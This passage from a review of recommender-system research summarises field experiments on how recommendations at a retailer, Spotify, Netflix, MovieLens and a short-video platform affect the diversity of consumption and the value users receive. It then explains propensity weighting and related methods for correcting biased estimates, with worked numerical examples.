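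The same comparison works for similarity between users, whose overlap signals a loss only if it exceeds what full information would produce. But it does not detect losses from changes in supply. Suppose jazz is worth 9 to a listener and pop is worth 2. While both are available, a system that plays her pop causes a regret of 7. If musicians then stop recording jazz because the system never recommends it, pop becomes the best music available. Her regret falls to zero even though she still gets a value of only 2.

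## Field evidence on the range of items people consume

In experiments on real platforms, recommendations made overall consumption more concentrated at a retailer but less concentrated at Spotify and Netflix. Their effect on the variety of each person's consumption also differed. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the comparison groups. The retailer's group saw no recommendations, Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts, and Netflix's had an older recommender.

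### A better recommender at Netflix

The largest and most recent of these experiments covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed the results. (All of them worked for Netflix during the project.)

The control group kept the recommender that Netflix was using when the test began. The treatment group had the version that most subscribers get, which changed during the test as Netflix released improvements. Engineers changed the ranking models' design, training and inputs, and the weight given to signals such as plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. They also added specialised models for parts of the service. None of the changes was designed to promote titles of a particular level of popularity.

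The study ranks titles by how often people in both groups played them, then compares each category's share between the groups:

| Titles | Share of recommendations | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 5% | Fell | Fell |
| Next 45% | Rose | Rose |
| Least popular 50% | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Among the most popular 5%, the biggest hits lost the most. Concentration, again measured by the sum of squared shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. A 1.2% fall is equivalent to going from plays spread evenly over 1,000 titles to plays spread evenly over 1,012. Plays probably changed less than recommendations because people also search for titles and continue series they have started.

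Each person's range also grew slightly. Subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles, while their total plays, which count every episode of a series, rose by 0.62%. The number of distinct titles doesn't measure how different those titles were from one another.

These results contradict a common prediction that better recommendations would help both hits and niche titles at the expense of those in the middle. Aridor and colleagues explain them with a model in which the system knows how popular each title is but has only noisy evidence of each viewer's personal taste for it. If personal tastes have a variance of 1, the system's score for a title is

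score = average appeal + α/(1 + α) × apparent personal taste

where α is the precision of the evidence. Popular titles have a higher α because more people have watched them, and improvements to the system raise α for every title. Suppose that an improvement triples α, from 1 to 3 for a middling title and from 0.1 to 0.3 for a niche one, and that the evidence happens to point to a viewer's true tastes:

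| Title | Average appeal | Her personal taste | True value to her | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Middling title | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| Niche title | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The old system recommends the hit, and the new one recommends the moderately popular title, which she likes more than the hit. The niche title would suit her best, but even the new system has too little evidence to recommend it. The same shrinkage leads the system in Haupt's model to play pop to jazz fans.

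The experiment is consistent with the model but isn't a strict test of it. In the model, improving a very poor system mainly helps hits, and improving an almost perfect one mainly helps niche titles. Aridor and colleagues assume that Netflix's system is somewhere in between, so the model could also have accounted for a different result.

### The prediction that recommenders favour bestsellers

Much of the earlier research tested a prediction that Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) derived from theoretical models and simulations in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. A recommender that learns from sales and ratings can't recommend a product with little history, even if people would like it. Popular products therefore get more recommendations, sell more and become even more likely to be recommended. Fleder and Hosanagar also showed that individual diversity could rise while collective diversity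 fell. Later simulations with real consumption data also produced this diversity paradox.

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) tested the prediction on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most users saw no recommendations. About 137,000 saw a panel of products headed "People who purchased this item also purchased", and about 125,000 saw a similar panel based on what people had viewed.

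Both panels made sales significantly more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. Because small groups can look more concentrated by chance, the study compared each treatment group with random samples of the control group. In a 2017 manuscript of the study, Lee and Hosanagar also report how purchases were spread over the retailer's subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers:

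| | No recommendations | Panel based on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Top subcategory's share of purchases | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories' share | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter of subcategories' share | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Other subcategories that buyers from a top-five subcategory also bought from (average) | 36.2 | 51.8 |

The last row suggests that people were combining products from more parts of the shop, even as popular subcategories took a larger share of sales. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that the panels helped people explore but led similar people to explore the same products.

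Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more. For example, a niche product might sell 103 units instead of 100 while a bestseller sells 1,100 instead of 1,000. The niche product's share of their combined sales then falls from 9.1% to 8.6%, although its seller is better off. So a fall in collective diversity doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are buying niche products.

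The experiment found no clear change in individual diversity, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. Only 16,774 users bought anything, and most of them bought a single item. The study calculated each person's Gini coefficient over everything the site sells, including items the person didn't buy, so the average was about 0.998 in every group.

### People who follow recommendations on MovieLens

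Two weeks is too short to show whether a person's tastes narrow over the years. In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) used long-term data from the film site MovieLens to study this question. They measured how similar films were by the tags users gave them, such as words describing a film's mood or subject. According to GroupLens' *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, the study compared groups of users at the start and end of their rating histories.

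The film recommender's suggestions became slightly narrower over time. But people who watched the recommended films narrowed their viewing less than people who didn't, and also gave films higher ratings. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor and colleagues try to explain this result with a model in which recommendations encourage cautious users to try unfamiliar items.

On MovieLens, however, people chose whether to follow recommendations. Those who did may have been more adventurous or already getting better recommendations. Comparing how each group changed over time accounts for lasting differences between them, but not for differences in how their tastes would have changed anyway.

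### Listening on Spotify

Spotify data can be used to compare the songs a person chooses with those recommended to them. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed 28 days of listening in July 2019 by more than 100 million people. They represented each song as a vector of 40 numbers, with similar vectors for songs that often appear on the same playlists. They then scored each listener by how similar their songs were, on average, to the centre of their listening, so a high score means a narrow range. Unlike the Gini coefficient, this score reflects how different the songs are from one another.

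For the vast majority of listeners, music that Spotify selected was less diverse than music they chose themselves. Listeners whose music became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to shift from Spotify's selections towards their own collections and playlists.

Anderson and colleagues stress that this association may not be an effect of the recommendations. People may put on an artist's radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. The score also depends on how many songs it covers. A single song gives a score of 1, two completely unrelated songs give 0.71, and four completely unrelated songs give 0.5. If someone listens to only a few songs that Spotify selected, that part of their listening may look narrow simply because it includes so few songs.

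"Selected by Spotify" also covers playlists that human editors compile. *Follow the guides*, a study of music streaming, reports that algorithms and editors may have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the listener, so combining the two could hide both effects.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free service who listened to its playlists of hits from particular decades. When Spotify ranked songs by similarity to a user's past listening instead of by popularity, listeners with narrow tastes played 26% more songs and those with broad tastes 10% more. The experiment didn't measure diversity, but it suggests that a platform seeking more plays gains most from recommending songs similar to a listener's past choices when that listener's tastes are already narrow.

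Knox and Datta (2020), in *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption*, found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music, which makes any two listeners more likely to overlap. After adjusting for this, they found that adoption made listeners less alike, especially heavy users. But Spotify also gives users a huge catalogue and a new way of paying, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its recommendations.

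### Personalised podcasts and popular podcasts

A randomised experiment on Spotify, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite of the diversity paradox. It included 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, all of them had a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a neural network picked for each person, based mainly on the music they played.

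The study measures individual diversity by the entropy of a person's listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime:

h = −Σ s_c ln s_c

where s_c is category c's share of the person's listening. Entropy is 0 for someone who listens to only one category and 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between two. The study also measures how far each listener's mix of categories is from the average mix, which it calls intragroup diversity.

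| | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Average entropy among those who played one | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Intragroup diversity | 0.710 | 0.753 |
| Gini coefficient of the 1,000 most-played podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 |

With personalised recommendations, each listener played a narrower range of podcasts, but listeners differed more from one another and their combined listening was less concentrated. Podcast plays per user rose by 29%.

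Personalisation attracted people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, so the fall in entropy could have come from a change in who was listening. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found a similar fall of 11%. Averaged over everyone in the experiment, entropy rises by 21%, because people who play nothing have an entropy of 0 and the treatment group had fewer of them.

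Entropy is also an imperfect measure of a person's range here. Listeners played only about 1.6 podcasts each in the control group and 1.5 in the treatment group, so their entropy depended heavily on how creators had labelled the podcasts. A listener who played one podcast with four category labels would have an entropy of 1.39, while a listener who played two podcasts from different categories, each with one label, would have only 0.69. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people playing podcasts with fewer labels.

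The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared, so two weeks of personalised recommendations don't seem to have changed people's habits for long. But Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone in late May, which would have made the groups more alike from then on. The experiment also can't show what years of such recommendations would do.

### Why the results differ

The comparison group can determine whether a recommender appears to concentrate consumption. Suppose the ten most popular items on a platform would get these shares of all plays:

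| What users see | Share of plays for the top ten items |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 20% |
| New personalised recommender | 30% |
| Older personalised recommender | 35% |
| The same popular items for everyone | 50% |

Researchers would report that the new recommender concentrated consumption if they compared it with no recommendations, but that it spread consumption out if they compared it with either of the other two. The results from the retailer, Spotify and Netflix could therefore all be correct, even if their recommenders had worked in the same way.

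The two systems also worked differently, which probably matters too. The retailer's panels relied on which products people had bought or viewed together, so they had little evidence about products with short histories. Spotify's model could use each person's music listening, which gave it evidence about people who had never played a podcast. In their review of earlier research, Lee and Hosanagar note that systems based on items' attributes tended to increase collective diversity, while collaborative filtering tended to reduce it.

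Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may also differ from the retailer's because they measured categories of content instead of sales of individual products. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient for individual podcasts also fell. The different comparison groups are a more likely reason for the difference in collective diversity. The choice of measure matters more for individual diversity, which the studies define variously as the number of titles, the spread over categories or the similarity of songs.

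The kind of product may also matter. Buying a kettle and a toy in the same week might not reveal much about a shopper's taste, while someone who likes one true crime podcast may well want another. Holtz and colleagues describe an experiment by Claussen and colleagues on a news website, in which personalisation narrowed what each person read, even in parts of the site that weren't personalised. On Spotify, too, the treatment group found slightly less diverse podcasts outside the home screen than the control group did.

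Finally, the experiments were too short or not designed to show much of the feedback loop. The retailer retrained its system every three days, but only for two weeks. Spotify chose its podcast recommendations before the experiment and never updated them, so its experiment had no feedback loop. The Netflix test lasted 60 days, but it measured the cumulative effects of new technology, not of repeatedly retraining the same model. These experiments therefore don't rule out the declines in diversity that simulations produce over many rounds of retraining.

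### The part that biased estimates play

No experiment described here separates the effect of biased estimates from the effect of recommendations in general. At the retailer, sales became more concentrated when the panels appeared. This may be partly because the system underestimated how much shoppers would like products with little sales history, as Fleder and Hosanagar predicted. But a system with perfect estimates would also have increased sales of widely liked products by helping shoppers find them. Similarly, podcast listeners may have kept to fewer categories because the system's estimates of their preferences were wrong, or because it correctly identified what they wanted.

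The Netflix experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of better estimates, because both groups got personalised recommendations, just from different versions of the system. The move away from hits suggests that the older version had recommended them too often. But the engineers also changed how much weight the system gave to different signals, so the new version may have had a slightly different objective as well as better estimates. And since nobody knows the subscribers' true tastes, the experiment can't show how much bias remains. The least popular half of the catalogue may have gained almost nothing because the new version still underestimates how much people would like those titles, or because few people would enjoy them.

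As with Chaney and colleagues' simulation, a cleaner test would train one group's model on ordinary records and the other's on an equal number of choices from randomly ordered lists. If the second group then consumed a wider range of items, biased training data would be the likely cause of the difference.

The two groups' data would have to stay separate during the test, or each group's choices would affect the other's recommendations. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, warn that in controlled studies generally, the treatment group's choices can similarly influence people in the control group. The test would also burden some users, who would have to choose from the random lists. Outside researchers could run it only with a platform's cooperation, which Pappalardo and colleagues describe as hard to get.

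## Field evidence on the value users receive

In field studies, personalised recommendations usually serve people better than a list of bestsellers. The value people lose to biased estimates is much harder to measure, because no platform knows its users' true tastes. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that began as a campaign to encourage people to go to bed.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

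*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to these clips' scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once they had received one clip. Everyone else got the ordinary feed.

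The study compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, against 2.3% of the control group. The treatment group then spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall. If the clips caused the whole late-night difference, people who received one because of the bonus nearly doubled their late-night use.

Late-night use was still 6.9% higher a week after the campaign ended and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Overall use stayed slightly less than 1% higher for six weeks, a difference that was only just statistically significant. After that, the study could no longer detect a difference.

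### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, and that the campaign accidentally corrected the mistake. In their model, the platform estimates a user's taste for a kind of content on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives that content the same share of the feed. If the estimate is too low, the user sees little of the content and has few chances to show that they like it. The platform does get some new data, and its revised estimate is

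new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

where ω is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the data are more informative. But retraining and changing a recommender is costly, so the platform acts only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than some threshold. Smaller differences fall in what Luo and colleagues call the inaction zone, and the feed stays as it was.

Suppose a user's true taste for celebrity videos is 0.6, the platform's estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. In the model, the feed's fit to the user equals 1 minus the squared gap between the user's true taste and the share of celebrity videos in the feed.

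| | Ordinary data | Data from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| ω | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New estimate | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Change from the old estimate | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Share of the feed afterwards | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| How well the feed suits the user | 0.84 | 0.96 |

With ordinary data, the platform leaves the feed unchanged and can do so again the next month. The campaign produces enough data to move the estimate out of the inaction zone, so the feed stays different after the bonus ends. The new feed still doesn't fully match the user's true taste, because one round of data corrects only part of the error.

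This resembles the music service that gave up on playlist B, except that here the platform keeps collecting a little data. It can escape the trap more easily than it seems, because the model allows for only one round of ordinary data, while a real platform could combine several. In the example, combining four rounds would move the estimate by 0.12, which is enough to trigger a change. An underestimate lasts much longer only if ordinary data contain almost no information about the neglected taste, or if the platform discards old data before enough accumulates.

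### Evidence for this explanation and against it

Users' feeds changed in ways that went beyond the reminders, as they should have if the system had learned something new about those users. The table shows how much larger or smaller each category's share of recommendations was in the treatment group than in the control group.

| Category | Share in the control group | Difference during the campaign | Difference over the next eight weeks |
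|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

These percentages are relative to small starting shares, so games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most. But celebrity entertainment gained less than games, and lost more than half of its gain after the campaign. This is evidence against the idea that the platform had discovered a neglected taste for celebrities, although it may have discovered a taste for light entertainment in general.

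Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. The clips might have persuaded people to enjoy late-night videos, or interested them as a novelty, but those effects should have faded quickly. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the share of recommended videos that people played should have risen more in celebrity-related categories than in others. It rose in almost every category, and the increase was not significantly larger in the related ones, though with only 38 categories the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. People also did not watch more live streams, which the campaign did not affect, so they had probably not become more attached to the app as a whole.

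Habit is harder to rule out. People who stay up late for a week may keep doing so, and the lasting effect was much stronger at night than over the whole day. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing what the system showed them. But the system uses the time of day when it scores videos. If it shows more games and fewer book reviews at 2 a.m., people who stay up later will see more games on average, even if the system has learned nothing new about their tastes.

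The model also predicts that feeds should change most for users whose preferences the system had estimated least accurately. Luo and colleagues couldn't observe these errors, so they divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content the system had been showing them. They expected the largest errors in the middle groups, where the system had some but not conclusive evidence of interest. The share of celebrity content did rise most in the second and third groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

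The campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user received in a day, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change. One clip can't have improved a whole week's feed by itself, so if their explanation is right, the system must have responded strongly to it within days. The true effect could be even larger than the measured one, because both groups' data train the same system, so the control group's feeds may have changed too.

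The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief change in recommendations can alter consumption for weeks, but weaker evidence that it did so by correcting an underestimate.

### Whether more late-night viewing is a gain

In the model, people watch more only when the feed suits them better, so any increase in viewing counts as a better match. Users played a larger share of what the system recommended, which is consistent with a better match. But the theory of impulsive clicking predicts that they would do the same if the feed had become harder to stop watching.

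The platform ran the campaign because it believed that late-night viewing costs people sleep. A viewer who enjoys an extra half hour of videos but is tired the whole next day may be worse off. Other viewers may work night shifts or have no other free time, and welcome better videos. Luo and colleagues leave the effect on welfare open and suggest combining experiments like theirs with surveys of users' well-being.

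The reminders may also have worked for users who had not opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign. Among these users, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this result was only marginally significant.

The platform's scores combine predictions of actions such as watching, liking and sharing, with weights that reflect its business goals. So when Luo and colleagues describe a taste as underestimated, they have evidence that the system underestimated engagement, but not that it underestimated utility.

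### Shoppers and personalised rankings

Shopping data is better for estimating value because people pay for what they choose. If a shopper picks a $650 sofa over a similar one for $600, its advantages over the cheaper sofa are probably worth at least $50 to her. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate consumer surplus in dollars.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomised experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair. Some shoppers saw products in a personalised order, while others all saw the same bestseller-based order. Personalisation led people to look at more products and buy more. The researchers then used a model of how people search to estimate both what shoppers gained and what the retailer was trying to achieve. They found that the retailer gave some weight to profit in its personalised ranking, but that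 the ranking still increased consumer surplus substantially.

The following example shows how both can be true:

| Ranking | Sofa the shopper buys | Value to her | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestsellers | A popular one | $620 | $600 | $20 |
| Personalised, with some weight on profit | A good match with a high margin | $690 | $640 | $50 |
| Personalised for her benefit alone | The best match | $700 | $630 | $70 |

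The retailer's ranking gives the consumer more than twice the surplus she would get from the bestseller list, but $20 less than she would get if the retailer didn't also care about profit. Biased estimates could cause a similar loss even at a retailer that cared only about her.

Uğurel and Yabe describe the gains in this experiment as unevenly distributed. Shoppers with unusual tastes probably have the most to gain from replacing a bestseller list, because the list already suits people with common tastes. A field experiment at another online retailer supports this idea. *How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023) finds that recommendations helped more in categories where tastes and prices varied more. The recommendations raised purchases mainly by helping people find products they valued more, and less by making the site easier to navigate or showing people more products.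 Shoppers also used the site's other search tools less when they had recommendations, so they might have found some of these products anyway.

These estimates assume that people choose what is best for them. That is more plausible for a sofa than for the next video, but a shopper can still misjudge how comfortable a sofa will be. The estimates also depend on how sellers respond. In slides on personalised hotel rankings, the economist Aaron Kaye reports that the rankings increase consumer surplus if hotels do not adjust their prices. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, higher prices offset most of a similar gain.

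### What Netflix would lose with a simpler recommender

Netflix subscribers don't pay for each title, so researchers can't use prices to measure what a recommendation is worth to them. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, instead estimate how much less people would watch if Netflix used a simpler recommender. They use 35 days of data from early 2025 on about two million American subscribers. In their model, a subscriber chooses one title each day, or none, according to

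appeal = match with the viewer's tastes + bonus if the system recommends it + chance

Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them, so it is hard to tell whether someone watched a title because of the recommendation. The researchers used the recommender's occasional random choices to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's existing interest. They also tested their model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix made some kinds of titles more prominent and others less so. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

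They then replaced the recommendations in the model:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Someone who now watches on 25 days a month would watch on | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | 24 days | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | 22 days | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | 21 days | −2.5% |

Concentration is again the sum of squared shares. The increase under matrix factorisation is equivalent to viewing going from an even spread over 1,000 titles to an even spread over about 730. The Gini coefficient hardly changed under any of the replacements, so the estimated loss of diversity depends heavily on the measure used.

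Most of the simulations that found harmful feedback loops used matrix factorisation or other older methods. If Netflix's current system spreads viewing much more widely than matrix factorisation would, those simulations may overstate how much current systems narrow consumption. But Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a better version might have come closer to Netflix's system.

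The estimated losses could be too small because the model assumes that people would trust poor recommendations as much as current ones. But they could be too large if people searched harder when recommendations got worse, as the retail experiment suggests they might.

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users. They expect that a service people keep paying for is good for them, but the bonus in their model could stand for several things. A recommendation might tell a viewer about a film she will love, save her ten minutes of browsing, or tempt her to watch something when she had meant to read. All three raise engagement, but their effects on her welfare differ. (Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.)

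### How recommendations change what people expect

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) studied what recommendations do for people by asking MovieLens users what they thought of films before and after the site recommended them. MovieLens doesn't sell films and has no reason to push one over another. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site rated highest and randomly divided them into three sets with nearly equal predicted ratings. The site could recommend films in the first set. It didn't recommend films in the second, but showed users their titles and posters and asked about them. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third. The main analysis followed 1,006 users over six months.

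The table shows the chance that a user watched a film the site recommended or asked about, and the chance for comparable films in the other sets.

| | All new ratings | Only films that users reported watching recently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Asked about | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.6% | 3.2% |

The second column is more reliable because a survey question can prompt people to rate a film they saw years ago. By that measure, reminding people that a film exists had little effect, while recommending it more than doubled the chance they would watch it.

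Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work partly by giving people information. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to like and less likely to watch films they were unsure about. When they were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them slightly more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. The direct effect was tiny, at about 0.06 stars for the most uncertain users, and there was no clear effect on average across all users. The study could only measure changes in beliefs about films that users still hadn't seen. The true effect may be larger, because the users whose minds changed most had probably watched the film.

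Recommendations also led users to find out more about films. The chance that a user opened a film's page, with its trailer and cast, rose from 1.2% to 5.7%. Among users who did so, expected ratings moved closer to the site's prediction by about 0.19 stars. In a later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), information affected the viewing choices of less experienced users the most.

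Biased estimates can therefore also affect what people find out for themselves. If the site underestimates how much Ben would like a comedy, he probably will never watch the trailer. The experiment does not show how often this happens.

The field evidence supports one assumption of the filter bubble model by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar. Users had similar expectations about similar films and were less certain about films unlike those they had already seen. Merely receiving a recommendation for a film didn't seem to make users more certain about others like it.

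### Room for improvement

All of these studies compare a live recommender with something simpler. To measure how much value users lose because of biased estimates, researchers would need to compare it with something better. Compiani and co-authors (2023) made a version of this comparison with data from the travel site Expedia. They estimated what travellers wanted and used the estimates to design a new ranking of hotels. They calculated that it would give travellers more consumer surplus than Expedia's own ranking and bring in more revenue.

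The new ranking also did better on both counts than ranking hotels by their utility to travellers. This makes sense if people tend to notice obviously attractive hotels wherever they appear, because the top positions are then more useful for hotels that people would otherwise overlook. A ranking based on accurate estimates can therefore still leave room for improvement, so the gap between Expedia's ranking and the new one does not measure bias alone.

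The Netflix results also show why beating a simple list proves little about how good the estimates are. With engagement under the present recommender set at 100, matrix factorisation scores 96 and the popularity list scores 88. A researcher comparing only the last two would correctly conclude that personalisation was better, but could not tell that engagement could be at least four points higher. Similarly, the present system beats all three replacements, but nobody knows what it would score with unbiased estimates, or how much of any further gain in engagement would also benefit viewers.

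## Methods for correcting the estimates

A platform that suspects its estimates are biased can reweight the data it already has or show people some items to collect better data. Both methods can make the estimates more accurate. The platform can also rearrange the list of recommendations, which changes only what users see. The gains reported from recent live tests are mostly small.

### Propensity weighting

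An item's propensity is the chance that a given user's rating of it reaches the records. Propensity weighting makes unlikely ratings count for more, much as a pollster counts each young respondent several times if few young people answer the phone. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this idea to matrix factorisation. If P_ui is the propensity for user u and item i, and there are N user-item pairs in all, a system's average error is approximately

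(1/N) × Σ (error for u and i) / P_ui

where the sum covers only the pairs with a recorded rating. A rating with a propensity of 0.1 counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar ratings that are missing.

The same formula can estimate an average rating. Suppose a viewer would give one star to 1,000 films and five stars to another 1,000. The propensity is 0.1 for the one-star films and 0.9 for the five-star films, so the records hold about 100 one-star ratings and 900 five-star ratings. Their plain average is 4.6. The weighted average is

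(100 × 1/0.1 + 900 × 5/0.9) / 2,000 = (1,000 + 5,000) / 2,000 = 3

which is correct. To train a recommender this way, a platform multiplies each error by 1/P_ui, so the model can't do well just by fitting the films that people like.

Weighting can also correct held-out tests. Schnabel and colleagues filled in a complete table of film ratings based on MovieLens data, then hid 95% of it, mostly low ratings. They compared two sets of predictions, one that wrongly gave five stars to some films that deserved one and another that gave five stars to an equal number that deserved four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. The usual held-out test put them at 0.011 and 0.173, so it ranked the worse predictions higher. The weighted test recovered both true values.

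In that test the researchers knew the propensities because they had hidden the ratings themselves. With real data they had to estimate them, and they did so differently for two datasets:

| | Yahoo songs | Coats in a simulated shop |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the propensities | The rating itself, with a small sample of randomly chosen songs | Recorded features, such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour |
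| Mean squared error without weighting | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Mean squared error with weighting | 0.99 | 1.09 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% for songs but only 9% for coats. The datasets differ in other ways, but the gap fits Marlin and colleagues' finding, from the same Yahoo data, that the largest gain depended on people rating songs they had not chosen.

### Rare observations

Weighted estimates are right on average, but a few rare ratings can swing them a long way. Suppose there are only ten films of each kind, and the records contain nine of the five-star ratings. On average they also contain one of the one-star ratings, but the number varies by chance:

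| One-star ratings recorded | Chance | Weighted average | Self-normalised average | Doubly robust average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 39% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 6% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each extra one-star rating raises the weighted average by half a star, when it should lower it, because the formula always divides by 20 films. The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead, so a one-star rating lowers the average. With so few films, its estimates average about 3.5 instead of the true 3, but this bias disappears as the data grow.

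The doubly robust method starts with a guessed rating for every film, then uses the weighted ratings to correct the guesses. In the table, the guesses are 1.5 for the one-star films and 5 for the others. The estimate is right on average if either the guesses or the propensities are correct, and it varies less when the guesses are good.

A platform can also overstate small propensities on purpose. Treating a propensity of 0.1 as 0.2 would halve the swings in the weighted average but lower its long-run value from 3 to 2.75. Schnabel and colleagues show that accepting some bias in return for smaller swings can be worthwhile.

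Reweighting cannot correct the estimate for an item whose propensity, the probability of being shown, is zero. Once the music service has stopped playing playlist B, its new records contain no data about B to reweight.

### Unmeasured causes

Weighting also fails when something the platform hasn't recorded affects both what people watch and how much they like it. Suppose 1,000 viewers look identical in the platform's data. Half have a friend who knows their taste and recommends a certain film. These viewers each have a 90% chance of watching it and would give it five stars. The other half each have a 10% chance of watching it and would give it one star.

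The platform sees that 500 of the 1,000 watched, so it gives everyone a propensity of 0.5. Every rating then counts twice, and the weighted average is

(450 × 5 × 2 + 50 × 1 × 2) / 1,000 = 4.6

Weighting has not brought the estimate any closer to the true average of 3. The figure of 0.5 is accurate for viewers with these recorded features, so more data of the same kind would not help. The doubly robust method has the same weakness if its guesses come from the same records.

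In *PUID*, Li (2026) tries to limit the damage by giving each propensity a range instead of a single value. The range is wider where recorded features are poor predictors of who saw what, and the model trains against the worst case within it. This assumes that hidden causes are weak wherever the recorded features predict exposure well, which can't be confirmed from ordinary records.

### Recent results for weighting

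Li compares these methods on three datasets, as does *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The scores below are the chance that a system ranks an item the user liked above one the user disliked, averaged over users, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Study and dataset | No correction | Weighting | Doubly robust | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, coats | 66.1% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 68.4% |
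| Li, Yahoo songs | 58.7% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| Li, KuaiRec videos | 67.8% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Zhang, coats | 66.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Zhang, Yahoo songs | 64.6% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 68.4% |
| Zhang, KuaiRand videos | 56.2% | 54.2% | 46.6% | 63.7% |

Weighting helped on all three of Li's datasets, but in the other study it helped only on the coat data. Its one large gain was on KuaiRec, where conditions favoured it. Li created the training data by deleting entries from a nearly complete table, and the chance of deletion depended on how users had responded. Weighting is designed to correct this kind of gap. On KuaiRand, which comes from the actual logs of the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, weighting made the rankings worse, and the doubly robust method did worse than guessing.

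Zhang and colleagues' method did best on all three of their datasets, but it trained directly on a large share of the responses to random items. When they removed its other main feature, a step that keeps the model close to one trained on ordinary logs, its score on random songs hardly changed. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the random data.

### Removing the loop's influence

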